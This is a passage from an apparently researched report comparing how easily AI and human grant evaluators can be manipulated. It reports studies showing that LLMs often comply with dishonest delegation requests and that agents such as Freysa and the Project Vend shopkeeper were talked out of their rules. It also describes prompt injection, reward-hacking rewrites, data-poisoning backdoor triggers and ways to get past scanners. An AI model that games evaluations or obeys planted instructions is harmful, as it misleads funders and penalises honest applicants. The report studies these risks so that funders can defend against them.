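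Asking the evaluator to look for injections is only a partial defense. Zhou and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the success of their original attacks, but the attacker recovered some of that success when told to avoid detection. Models rarely report injections unprompted, so a funder would usually not learn who had tried to cheat, whether or not the attempt worked. In the Wharton study, frontier models mentioned the hidden instruction in only 1.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, did so in 0.1%, and GPT-4o mini, which was easily fooled, never did.

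Some later models react more visibly to hidden instructions. The security company Reco found that Opus 4.8 usually pointed out an injected instruction and explained why it was refusing, while Fable 5 returned a blank response in about half of Reco's prompt-injection tests. A blank response leaves a proposal without a score, so the funder has to decide in advance how to treat one. Treating blank responses as rejections would penalize honest applicants whose text happened to trigger one.

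A separate scanner can check the document before the evaluator sees it. Anthropic combines this kind of scanner with a program that blocks dangerous actions, and The Decoder reports that together they cut successful attacks on Opus 5 in browser tests from 3.7% to zero. A grant evaluator would benefit mainly from the scanner, because giving a high score is a normal part of its job and the second program would not block it.

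Scanners can also reject honest applicants. A good proposal on AI manipulation, one of CRANE's suggested topics, might well quote a prompt injection as an example. A person should check any flagged proposal before the funder accuses anyone.

A human check can also lead to punishment. Hidden instructions are easier to punish than lobbying because they stay in the submitted file, while a phone call to a reviewer may leave no record. Funders can search old applications whenever their tools improve, so an applicant who gets past this year's scanner could still lose the grant later. ICML's search shows that a late discovery may come at an awkward time, and a funder would need grant terms that let it recover the money.

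## Can an applicant sway an AI with wording, status or argument?

In a rewriting attack, an applicant rewords a document to raise an AI evaluator's score without changing the substance. A filter for hidden instructions won't remove the new wording, which looks like ordinary editing. Applicants can also mention an impressive name, flatter the evaluator or argue with its verdict. Researchers have tried all of these tactics on LLMs, mostly with conference papers and benchmark questions, because funders keep proposals confidential.

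### Rewording the abstract

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Lin Li, Yarin Gal and colleagues, mainly at Oxford, tried to get better AI reviews for 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI, by changing only the abstract. They tried rewording the abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's contribution. In each round, an LLM usually wrote four new versions of the abstract, an AI reviewer scored the paper six times with each version, and the best version became the starting point for the next round. Five rounds took about five minutes and cost $1 for a ten-page paper.

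An attack counted as a success if the average score from eight AI reviews rose and a statistical test put the probability of such a rise by chance below 5%. At least one of the three kinds of rewording succeeded for about 38% of papers. Chance alone would produce at most about 15% across three tries, so the effect is real. The team also reports that scores rose at least slightly for more than 60% of papers, but this is much weaker evidence. Even if rewording had no effect, the best of three new sets of reviews would beat the original up to three quarters of the time.

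Successful attacks raised the score by 1.31 points out of 10 when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviewer and by 0.88 when GPT 5.4 Mini was. If the other papers gained nothing, the average gain across all papers was between 0.3 and 0.5 points.

The attacks worked best on papers that the AI had first rejected, succeeding more than half the time, compared with less than 30% of the time on borderline papers. This is worrying for triage, where a low score can end an application. But a paper that scored badly through bad luck will tend to score higher on a second reading, even if its abstract hasn't changed. Averaging eight reviews reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. After rewriting, papers that had first scored 1 to 3 rose by 1.42 points on average, while those that had scored 8 to 10 fell by 0.88.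 The rewriting probably didn't make the good papers much worse, so much of this looks like scores drifting back towards the middle.

An abstract reworded to raise one model's score often raised other models' scores too. When the Oxford team switched to a different reviewing model or different instructions, fewer attacks succeeded, but the successful ones raised scores by about as much. Rewording the abstract worked less often in longer documents. Among 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, where the abstract was about 1.5% of the text, it succeeded for four with Gemini and for one with GPT, and chance alone would produce one success in 20.

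The abstract may matter so much because LLMs can guess quality from very little text. Sandström and Thelwall point out that this holds for journal articles as well as for the old Swedish proposals. A model that can guess this well from the abstract may keep relying on it even when it has the whole paper.

### Would people have fallen for it too?

The Oxford team did not test any human readers. Their definition of the attack requires experts to rate both versions about equally, but they assumed experts would do so because the experiments and conclusions stayed the same. Human reviewers might also have preferred some of the new abstracts, so the study shows that AI reviewers respond to wording, but not whether they respond more than people do.

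The team argues that the AI wasn't simply rewarding clearer writing, because scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, and the new abstracts were no more fluent. But they measured fluency by how predictable the text was to GPT-2 XL, an old language model, and an abstract can be clear without being predictable. In *Review Arcade* (2026), superficial automated edits raised the overall AI score of 36% of papers, but that study also leaves open whether people would have accepted the edited versions.

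*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* reports that rewriting helped papers by roughly similar amounts whether human reviewers had rated them high or low. This is another sign that the rewriting works more by manipulation than by persuasion, at least on average.

Some of the same rewriting is well meant. *APRES* (2026) describes an automated rewriter intended to help good research that reviewers sometimes reject because they can't follow it. The rewriter improves a paper's presentation without changing its results, and it raised the predicted impact of every group of papers, from clear rejections to clear acceptances. A funder couldn't tell from the final text whether the author wanted to be understood or to game the score.

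### Laundering a whole paper

Baumann, Pei, Koyejo and Hovy tested paper laundering on 60 ICLR submissions in their ICML 2026 position paper, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They gave an LLM each full paper and an AI reviewer's first review of it, and had the LLM rewrite the paper once. They tried all 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by 0.45 points out of 10 on average, and the rewriting cost about $0.25 a paper.

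The rewriters were instructed to address the reviewer's criticisms, so they changed more than style. Most edits were stylistic, but some added interpretations that the experiments did not support. An author who submits such a paper without checking it risks committing misconduct, which is a further drawback of the attack. The rewriters also used both cautious words such as "may" and emphatic words such as "robust" more often, so a funder can't tell from a simple word count what the reviewers were rewarding.

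How much a rewrite raises a paper's score depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, rewrites by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 gained 0.29 points on average under standard reviewing instructions and 0.46 under strict ones, while rewrites by GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing under either. Telling the reviewer to be strict evidently didn't protect against manipulation. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which tested papers rewritten in various styles, also found that changing the reviewer's instructions did not alter the direction or significance of any effect.

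A gain of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10 corresponds to 0.25 on the British funder's six-point scale. If the effect carried over to proposals and to Gemma, it would lift an average proposal above about 80% of the field in the first engineering call. If every applicant used the same rewrite, most of the advantage would cancel out, and any who still wrote their own text would be at a disadvantage. The funder would also have more similar proposals to read, since Baumann and colleagues found that laundering made papers more alike.

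### What an AI reviewer overlooks

An applicant doesn't need persuasive wording if the evaluator misses the proposal's flaws. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) planted defects in six real EPSRC computer science proposals and had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, review them. They devised 42 kinds of defect and collected more than 7,000 reviews. Other LLMs judged whether each review had criticised the defect or an obvious consequence of it. Overall, the reviews caught 21.2% of the defects.

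| Type of defect | Example | Share caught (a partial mention counts as half) |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the call | The call asks for a theme that the proposal does not cover | 41% |
| Funding | The budget is inflated | 33% |
| Timeline | The work has too little time | 21% |
| Impact | Irrelevant organisations replace the key partners | 15% |
| Team | Key staff are missing or replaced | 10% |
| Clarity | The methods are vague | 6% |

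The figure for fit is the least relevant to manipulation, because the researchers planted those defects in the funder's call and did not change the proposal. The figure for the team is more troubling, because a funder would want to know that the person meant to run the experiments was missing. Thorne and colleagues suggest that the model missed unclear writing because LLMs learn to fill gaps from context, which is useful in an assistant but lets vague applicants escape criticism.

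Nobody tested human reviewers on the altered proposals, so the model's 21.2% detection rate could be better or worse than a panel's. A busy person might also let some of the slighter defects pass, such as unexplained acronyms. A larger model would probably catch more. The funder's method also mattered. The model caught 29% of defects when it reviewed a proposal section by section, but 17% when it read everything at once. Having it play five different reviewers and combine their views also caught only 17%, at much greater expense.

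### Names and persuasive phrases

Grant applications usually say where the applicant works, and a model may take that as a sign of quality. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review 100 papers from ICLR 2025, a quarter of them rejected. A sentence attributing the paper to a world-leading lab raised its score by 0.25 points out of 10 on average, while attributing it to a lesser-known institution lowered the score by 0.72.

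The sentence was in the instructions to the model, and the papers were anonymous. Its placement could reasonably suggest that whoever wrote the instructions thought the institution mattered. The test therefore resembles a funder passing on an applicant's affiliation more than an applicant boasting about it. An applicant can't easily change employer, but could add a famous partner who does very little. The funder could hide names from the model, but would then need someone else to judge whether the team can do the work.

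Wang and colleagues also changed how confident the wording of the papers' claims was. Cautious wording lowered scores by 0.39 points on average. Bold wording didn't raise scores, which fell slightly, by 0.10 points with Gemini and 0.24 with GPT 5.1. Applicants therefore have little reason to exaggerate to these models, but some reason to remove honest caveats. Part of the penalty for caution may be fair, because saying that a method "may" work is a weaker claim than saying that it does.

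Direct appeals to the evaluator had smaller effects on older models. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added a persuasive sentence to maths solutions containing deliberate errors and had 14 LLM judges grade them. They tried seven techniques, including flattery, an expert's endorsement and a plea for pity. The added sentence doesn't correct the maths, so any increase in score is unearned, which makes this a cleaner test than rewording an abstract.

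The largest increases in score were about 8%. The most effective technique was to suggest that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. This raised scores in 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and question set that the researchers analysed most closely, by an average of 3.55% in those 22, or a little over a tenth of a point on the scale of 0 to 5. Pleas for pity raised scores in only seven of the combinations, and by less than 1% there. Larger models were not reliably harder to sway, and warning the judges only partly reduced the effect.

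Most of these phrases would look ridiculous in a grant proposal, and a human reviewer may well mark down an applicant who says they trust the reviewer's expertise. But if the AI rejects half the proposals before anyone reads them, an applicant who would otherwise be rejected at that stage loses nothing by trying such a phrase.

### Arguing with the verdict

EPSRC applicants can reply to their reviewers, which gives them another chance to sway an AI evaluator if it reads the reply. When Wang and colleagues answered an AI's criticisms with a confident reply containing no new evidence, the AI raised papers' scores by 0.53 points on average and lowered none. They compared these scores with the ones before the reply, so some of the increase could have come from asking the model to look again.

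Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, compared how often AI verdicts change with and without a challenge. They showed GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, 100 pairs of chatbot answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. Repeating the question changed only 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. They then challenged the verdicts by expressing doubt, claiming that experts disagreed, or giving reasons for one of the answers.

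In the one-sided test, the challenge always favoured the answer the judge had just rejected. In the balanced test, the challenge favoured an answer chosen without regard to the judge's first verdict.

| | One-sided test | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed, all challenges | 49% | 19.4% |
| Verdicts that changed after an appeal to experts | 74% | 31.7% |
| Agreement with human preferences before the challenge | 67% | 63.7% |
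| Agreement after an appeal to experts | 48% | 60.5% |

The one-sided design makes a large loss of accuracy likely. If a judge agrees with people two times out of three, a challenger who always opposes the judge's verdict argues for the worse answer two times out of three. Most reversals will then be mistakes, even if the judge ignores the content of the argument. The judges in the one-sided test did only slightly better than a judge who ignored the content would, reversing 54% of their wrong verdicts and 45% of their right ones. In the balanced test, the challenge supported the judge's first choice about half the time, so the judge had less reason to abandon a correct verdict.

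In the balanced test, the judges chose the answer the challenge favoured 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request. They must therefore have changed their minds about as often when the challenge agreed with them as when it opposed them, so being questioned made them change some verdicts but didn't move them towards the challenger's answer overall. The figures imply that the judges reversed only about 18% of the verdicts the challenge opposed, well below the 49% in the one-sided test. Which side the challenge took can't explain that whole gap, and the two tests may have differed in some other way.

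For a funder that hears appeals, the one-sided test is more realistic. Only rejected applicants appeal, so nearly every argument the model receives will be against its verdict. These applicants also don't need to steer the model precisely, since they only need to get the verdict changed. The balanced test is a better measure of whether someone can push a judge towards a chosen outcome, and in that test these two judges were hard to steer.

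The judges' stated confidence didn't help identify weak verdicts, because it was at least 70 out of 100 every time, even for verdicts they soon reversed. Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring a judge to identify a substantive error before changing its verdict. A funder could also send factual corrections to a fresh copy of the model, which would score the corrected application without seeing the first verdict or the complaint. This would let applicants correct mistakes without giving them a verdict to argue against.

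### Allocators under pressure

Most of these tests ask an LLM for a score, but a few have had one allocate resources. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 LLMs hand out tasks, which represented job opportunities, to 12 smaller AI models of varying ability. Giving most tasks to the strongest recipients was efficient but unequal. The researchers then pressured ten of the allocators, for example by threatening penalties for inequality or promising rewards for sharing tasks more evenly.

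Threats and promises each raised fairness by an average of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points, from levels between 35 and 69. This is weak evidence about whether applicants can sway an AI, because the pressure came from the operator's instructions. An allocator that shares more evenly when its operator demands it may simply be following instructions. The experiment does show that a sentence with no information about the recipients can change who gets what.

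In the same benchmark, each recipient started with a public rating, a form of status, and some of the leading LLMs, including GPT-5, kept trusting those ratings after seeing how the recipients performed. A simple rule gave each task to whoever had received the fewest, so threats and status could not affect it. It scored 36.5 on the combined measure of fairness and efficiency, compared with 30.1 for the best LLM.

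In Freysa, an online game launched in November 2024, an AI agent controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to hand it over. Players paid a fee for each message they sent trying to get it to release the money. The first 481 messages failed. The 482nd won about $47,000 by getting the agent to treat the function for paying money out as one for taking money in. This tactic was closer to a forged instruction than to an argument about who deserved the money.

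In Project Vend (2025), Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Staff talked it into giving out discount codes and free items, and the shop lost money. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, the model announced a plan to end the discounts, but within days it brought them back after another friendly request.

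Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025, with newer models and an AI manager to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, the shop gave away half as many items, and it mostly stopped losing money. However, the AI manager still approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to fixed procedures, such as making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The nearest equivalent for a grant evaluator would be a list of checks it must complete before giving or changing a score.

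## Can an AI evaluator be captured by the people who build and run it?

The people who build an AI evaluator or write its instructions could capture it and tilt every decision it makes. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, has argued that a machine is immune to this. In September 2025 he appointed an AI avatar called Diella as minister for public procurement, and Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) quotes his promise that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Anliker reports in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung that Rama called Diella his daughter and "very loyal to her father", although he also said there was no risk of nepotism because she has no cousins.

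The people who train a model and write its instructions have careers, friends and financial interests that could influence their work, though Rama is right that Diella itself has no relatives to favour.

### The developer

Most research on developers' influence concerns self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text too highly. As *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, comparing a model's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers can't distinguish bias from merit, because its own answers may be better. A fairer test compares the model's score for its own answer with a trusted score for the same answer.

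*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) ran a similar test with medical questions, comparing how each model ranked its own answer with how a panel of other models ranked it. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the panel did. Removing the scoring guide did not weaken the bias. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by only about 8%, so hiding the names would not have helped. But in the tests reported in *UDA* (2025), the bias ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own answers. Models can also favor answers from related models, according to research cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026).

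Applicants who happen to write with the same model a funder uses for scoring may therefore score higher. Research cited in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that the bias grows when a model repeatedly refines its own text, and many applicants use models this way. If a funder announced which model it used, applicants would also have a reason to buy access to that model from its developer.

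However, a model that favours its own writing does not necessarily favour its developer. It might well give the same bonus to a proposal attacking its developer, provided it had written the proposal. These experiments give no sign that any developer intended the bias, and they leave open whether commercial models favour their makers' business. A funder could test for this fairly cheaply by taking proposals that would help or harm an AI company, swapping in the names of its competitors, and checking whether the scores change.

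### Text planted in advance

Outsiders can also influence a model by adding text to the web pages that developers use for training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much text this takes. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models of four sizes from scratch. They included documents in the training data that taught the models to respond to a particular trigger phrase.

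The attack worked on every size of model with 250 such documents but failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but they did not need more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. An attacker who can get text into the training data therefore needs far less poisoned text than researchers had assumed.

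However, the planted behaviour was very narrow. When the trigger appeared, the model produced gibberish, which would not help an applicant. In smaller experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened that effect. The study did not test whether a trigger could raise a score while leaving a sensible review, which is what a manipulator would want. The largest models had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. An attacker would also have to plant the text long before the funding call and guess which model the funder would choose. That seems like too much effort for one £50,000 grant, but it could be worthwhile for a company that bids for public contracts every year.

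The result closest to grant scoring came from fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Souly and colleagues taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger phrase, so the phrase reversed a decision instead of scrambling the text. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Funders that fine-tune a model on their own records should therefore care who produced those records. Models trained on reviewers' scores, like those of the "la Caixa" Foundation, could continue any long-standing preference those reviewers had for certain kinds of project, even after the reviewers had left.

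An evaluator that searches the web while scoring is easier to influence, because new pages can affect its scores before the next round of training. An interested party can publish several pages praising its own method, and the evaluator may treat them as independent opinions, as officials may do with comments from company-funded charities.

### The humanities grants

The best-documented case of an operator steering an AI evaluator occurred at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal funder. In April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, chose the grants, and neither had any experience of grant-making. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the federal judge's ruling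 in the resulting lawsuits, describes how they chose them.

President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH's staff had rated each grant for its connection to those themes. Justin Fox, one of the DOGE pair, then looked for more grants to cut among those the staff had marked as unconnected. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no with a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor his colleague read the applications.

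When asked whether projects related "at all" to DEI, ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes, and for the restoration of the oldest building in Albany, New York. Fortune (2026) reports that a museum lost $350,000 for a new heating and air-conditioning system. The question probably caused many of these answers, because its theme was broad and the words "at all" made a yes more likely. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had also inferred which answer Fox wanted. That is a guess, but anyone with the descriptions could investigate it by asking instead whether each project was mainly about DEI.

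NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that DOGE had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare the grants whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, and the two men refused. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

The government argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". In May 2026 she ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

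Whether this was capture is debatable. Elected governments may set priorities for public money, within legal limits, and no industry seems to have gained from the cuts. But if Carpenter's test is whether decisions serve the statute's purposes, these decisions moved away from those purposes. Congress had told NEH to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture, including the culture of minorities. An operator could use the same method to help a particular company, by choosing a question that the company's bids would pass.

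DOGE did not need an LLM for this either. *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that federal agencies used keywords to screen and terminate over a thousand research grants at the University of California. A keyword list is crude, but an outsider who obtains it can work out exactly which grants it will catch. Even the person who put an undefined question to ChatGPT could not predict the result.

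### Albania's AI minister

The Albanian case concerns the honesty of the people who control the system. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In December 2025, prosecutors placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest.

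IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege senior AKSHI officials rigged tenders for a criminal group and took kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against AKSHI tenders. Authorities have ordered more than €40 million in assets seized. By August 2026 the two officials faced charges, but no one had been indicted and the investigation was continuing.

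The accused officials ran AKSHI, the agency that controls Diella. If Diella scored bids, they could have influenced how it did so, and a firm with friends at AKSHI would not need to fool the AI. Nothing in these accusations suggests that anyone tampered with Diella, and its own development was not among the suspect tenders. Tirana Times reports that stories about the avatar taking a bribe were fake.

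It is also unclear what Diella decides. A German expert analysis from December 2025, which Charter 97 describes, credited it with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. Yet eight months later the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. *Më pak burokraci* (JavaNews.al, 2026) reports that its visible role in November 2026 was to present a procurement reform in a video message. Diella is therefore weak evidence about either honest or captured AI evaluators.

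Dr Hoxhaj, an expert quoted in Alfapress' reprint of a *New York Times* article, was more hopeful, noting that the government had not interfered with the investigation. That counts in favour of Albania's prosecutors, who found the alleged scheme with no reported help from Diella.

### Would a person have refused?

An official who wants a dishonest result from a human panel has to ask people who may refuse the request or report it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people and LLMs go along with such requests. In one task, participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls. In the other, they reported their earnings, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross as a tax. Some participants wrote instructions for another person or an LLM to do the reporting. The human agents earned a bonus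 for following the instructions.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports how often agents carried out requests to cheat as much as possible. The main comparison used GPT-4.

| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Three other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also usually complied. All four date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may refuse more often. The requests were also blatant. An operator who wanted to favour an established contractor would more likely tell the evaluator to give extra weight to a long record of public contracts, and a human panel might also accept that criterion without suspicion. People sometimes show favour without being asked, as the American patent examiners apparently did towards their future employers.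 The experiments are good evidence that people resist openly dishonest orders more than AI models do, but such orders are only one of several kinds of pressure.

Köbis and colleagues also found that people cheat more when they can avoid spelling out what they want. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls. The share fell to about 75% when they had to write exact rules for a machine, and to about 15% when they only set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit. Funders could therefore require precise scoring criteria. An instruction to favour proposals that "fit our priorities" works much like the dial, because the person who writes it never has to say whom it will exclude.

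The most effective safeguard was to end the participant's instructions with a sentence explicitly prohibiting the specific form of cheating. This would help a funder whose staff give careless instructions, but it would do little against a dishonest operator, who could delete the sentence. Protection against the operator has to come from the developer's training or from an outsider who can inspect the system.

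### What an audit can find

An AI evaluator's instructions are written down, so an outsider can inspect them if the operator keeps them, but there is no such record of a panel member's private reasons. In the NEH case, the spreadsheets preserved the question and ChatGPT's explanation for each grant, so McMahon could show how poor the reasoning was. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

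An auditor can also test an AI evaluator for bias by rerunning it, whereas detecting bias in a human reviewer requires waiting for dozens of real decisions. The auditor can take a few dozen old proposals, change only the name of the company that would benefit, and have the evaluator score each version many times. This works only if the funder has kept the exact version of the model, the instructions and the applications. It may be impossible to rerun a commercial model after its developer withdraws it.

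However, operators may not cooperate. The government first gave the court 27 documents about the NEH terminations, and none of them mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more only after a court order, and these revealed the use of ChatGPT. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, has since published spreadsheets and videos of the testimony. Few rejected applicants could afford to force such a disclosure. Albania's government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but that promise means little until someone outside the government can see the records.

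Funders have one good reason to keep the instructions secret, because applicants could use them to game the scores. To avoid this, funders could give an outside body a copy of the instructions and the model's version number before the call opens, then publish both after the awards. An operator could then no longer change the criteria unnoticed once the bids were in.

Even a full audit could miss a planted trigger. The poisoned models that Souly and colleagues trained behaved normally until the trigger appeared, so rerunning ordinary applications would not expose it. An auditor would be more likely to find it by searching the winning applications for odd phrases and checking whether their scores fell when the phrases were removed. The auditor also needs to be independent of the operator. If an agency hired someone to check its own AI evaluator, that person would have the same incentive as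 the auditors in Gujarat who were chosen by the factories they audited.

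## Which is easier to manipulate when both are measured the same way?

Researchers usually test AI evaluators by attacking them and recording how far the scores move, so they know about every attempt, including the failures. Research on human evaluators mostly uses real decisions, comparing the results of applicants who had a friend, a fee or a donation behind them with those of applicants who did not. These researchers rarely know who asked for a favour, and they miss any influence that leaves no pattern in the data.

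This can badly distort a comparison. In the Chinese academies, a hometown tie made election 39% more likely, which is about five percentage points on a base of 13.7%. That figure averages over everyone with a tie, and many of them presumably never asked for help. If only one in ten asked, and only they benefited, asking raised their chances by more than 50 points. A staged experiment would have found this larger effect because it counts only attempts.

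The AI studies have the opposite gap because they measure the effect of a trick but not how many applicants would try it. They also mostly report that effect in points on a scoring scale, not as a change in the chance of winning.

### What an attempt is worth

Both kinds of manipulation can be put on one scale by asking what an attempt is worth to the person making it. The manipulator's expected gain is

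Δp·V − c − q·F

where Δp is the added chance of winning, V the value of the prize, c the cost of the attempt, q the chance of being caught and F the penalty, in money. The attempt pays if the result is above zero.

Suppose a hypothetical award is worth £50,000 and a rewriting attack adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning. If the attack costs about £1, roughly the cost of the cheap attacks on AI reviewers, the attempt is worth 0.1 × £50,000 − £1, or £4,999, before any penalty. To deter it, the funder needs q·F, the chance of detection times the penalty, to be about £5,000. The penalty therefore has to be worth £500,000, ten times the award, if the funder catches one manipulator in a hundred, or £50,000 if it catches one in ten.

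Taking the money back is a limited penalty because a funder can only recover money it has paid out. If the trick raises an applicant's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, a funder with no other penalty would have to catch a third of all manipulators to deter them. Where no rule forbids applicants from rewording a proposal with an LLM, the penalty F is zero, so better detection doesn't deter anyone. The funder then has to make the trick less effective or harder to carry out.

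The same calculation works for approaching a reviewer, though most of the inputs are guesses. The earlier estimate from Swiss and British figures was that one friendly reviewer out of three adds about six percentage points to an applicant's chance, and three add about 20. Suppose each approach costs £500 in time and favours owed and has a 1% chance of being detected, and that a five-year ban would cost the applicant £200,000.

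| | Rewriting for an AI | Approaching one reviewer | Approaching all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of winning | 10 points | 6 points | 20 points |
| Value of that chance | £5,000 | £3,000 | £10,000 |
| Cost | £1 | £500 | £1,500 |
| Expected penalty | £0 | £2,000 | £5,940 |
| Expected gain | £4,999 | £500 | £2,560 |

On these numbers, approaching one reviewer is barely worthwhile for an applicant, and it stops being worthwhile if the chance of being caught rises above 1.25%. Approaching all three is more worthwhile, because a bigger boost moves the applicant into a more crowded part of the ranking, but it too stops being worth it once each approach carries a risk of about 1.4%. A funder could plausibly raise the risk that much, for example by making it easy for reviewers to report approaches, but no comparable measure would deter the rewriting.

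The size of the award matters as much as the type of evaluator. With the same inputs, rewriting is worthwhile for any award above £10, while approaching one reviewer is worthwhile only above about £42,000. Small grants have therefore had some protection from lobbying, since hardly anyone would risk a five-year ban for £5,000. An AI evaluator removes that protection, which is awkward because Thelwall and colleagues thought an LLM might be allowed to decide small grants alone.

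The order reverses for large awards. For a £1 million award, approaching all three reviewers would be worth about £193,000 and rewriting about £100,000, because the favours and the ban would cost the same as before.

The formula leaves out conscience and fear. Nearly everyone who reported their own die rolls in the delegation experiments was honest, although lying would have earned them more money. Such people would presumably be very reluctant to pay a bribe, whatever its size. Fewer of them would be reluctant to ask a chatbot to improve an abstract, so the gap in c is probably wider than the one between £1 and £500 once reluctance is counted.

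### Rehearsing in private

An applicant who phones the wrong reviewer can't take the call back, but one with access to the model can rehearse in private.

Suppose each rewrite changes the AI judge's score by a random amount, drawn independently from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The largest of 100 such draws is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the best of 100 rewrites gains about 1.25 points. If the applicant has to choose the rewrite using a stand-in model whose reactions correlate at 0.6 with the real judge's, the expected gain falls to 60% of that, or about 0.75 points.

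| Rewrites tried | Gain if chosen on the real judge | Gain if chosen on a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.97 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of rewrites adds less than the one before, and a good stand-in for the funder's model soon helps an applicant more than extra attempts do. In this example, a funder that hides its choice of model removes 40% of the applicant's gain. To limit the gain from the best of 100 rewrites to a quarter of a point, the funder would have to reduce the correlation between the stand-in's scores and its own model's scores to 0.2.

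If the applications' scores have a standard deviation of one point and the top fifth win, a gain of 0.75 points raises a typical applicant's chance of winning from 20% to about 46%, and a gain of 1.25 points raises it to about 66%. A gain of only about 0.3 points would produce the increase of ten percentage points in the worked case.

Applicants to human panels can also test their wording, by showing drafts to colleagues. Suppose a colleague reads three versions, wording sways people as much as it sways the model, and the colleague's reactions correlate with the reviewer's at 0.24, which is how closely British reviewers agreed about whole proposals. Choosing the colleague's favourite would then gain about 0.1 points, less than a seventh of the gain from using the stand-in model. Panels are harder to manipulate this way because people read few drafts and disagree with each other. The correlation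 for wording alone might be higher or lower than for whole proposals.

Real rewrites are unlikely to be independent, and the best of a hundred similar versions gains less than the table suggests. Scores are also noisy. If the random error in a single reading is as large as the effect of rewording, choosing the best version from one reading of each loses about 30% of the gain. Averaging six readings, as the Oxford team did, reduces the loss to about 7%.

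A search that builds each round on the last can do better than independent draws. The attacks in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* mostly used 20 rewrites each. For one paper on which the usual attack had failed to find a significantly better abstract, an attack with ten times as many rounds, costing about 17 times as much, raised the rating by around one point on top of the half point gained before. With independent draws, ten times as many rewrites would have raised the expected gain by only about 50%. The result comes from a single paper, but it suggests that richer applicants could buy an advantage.

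### People and AI facing the same trick

Few published experiments have tested people and LLMs on the same manipulated material. The main ones concern search engines, shopping, literature, investment and law, so a funder has to extrapolate from them to grant proposals.

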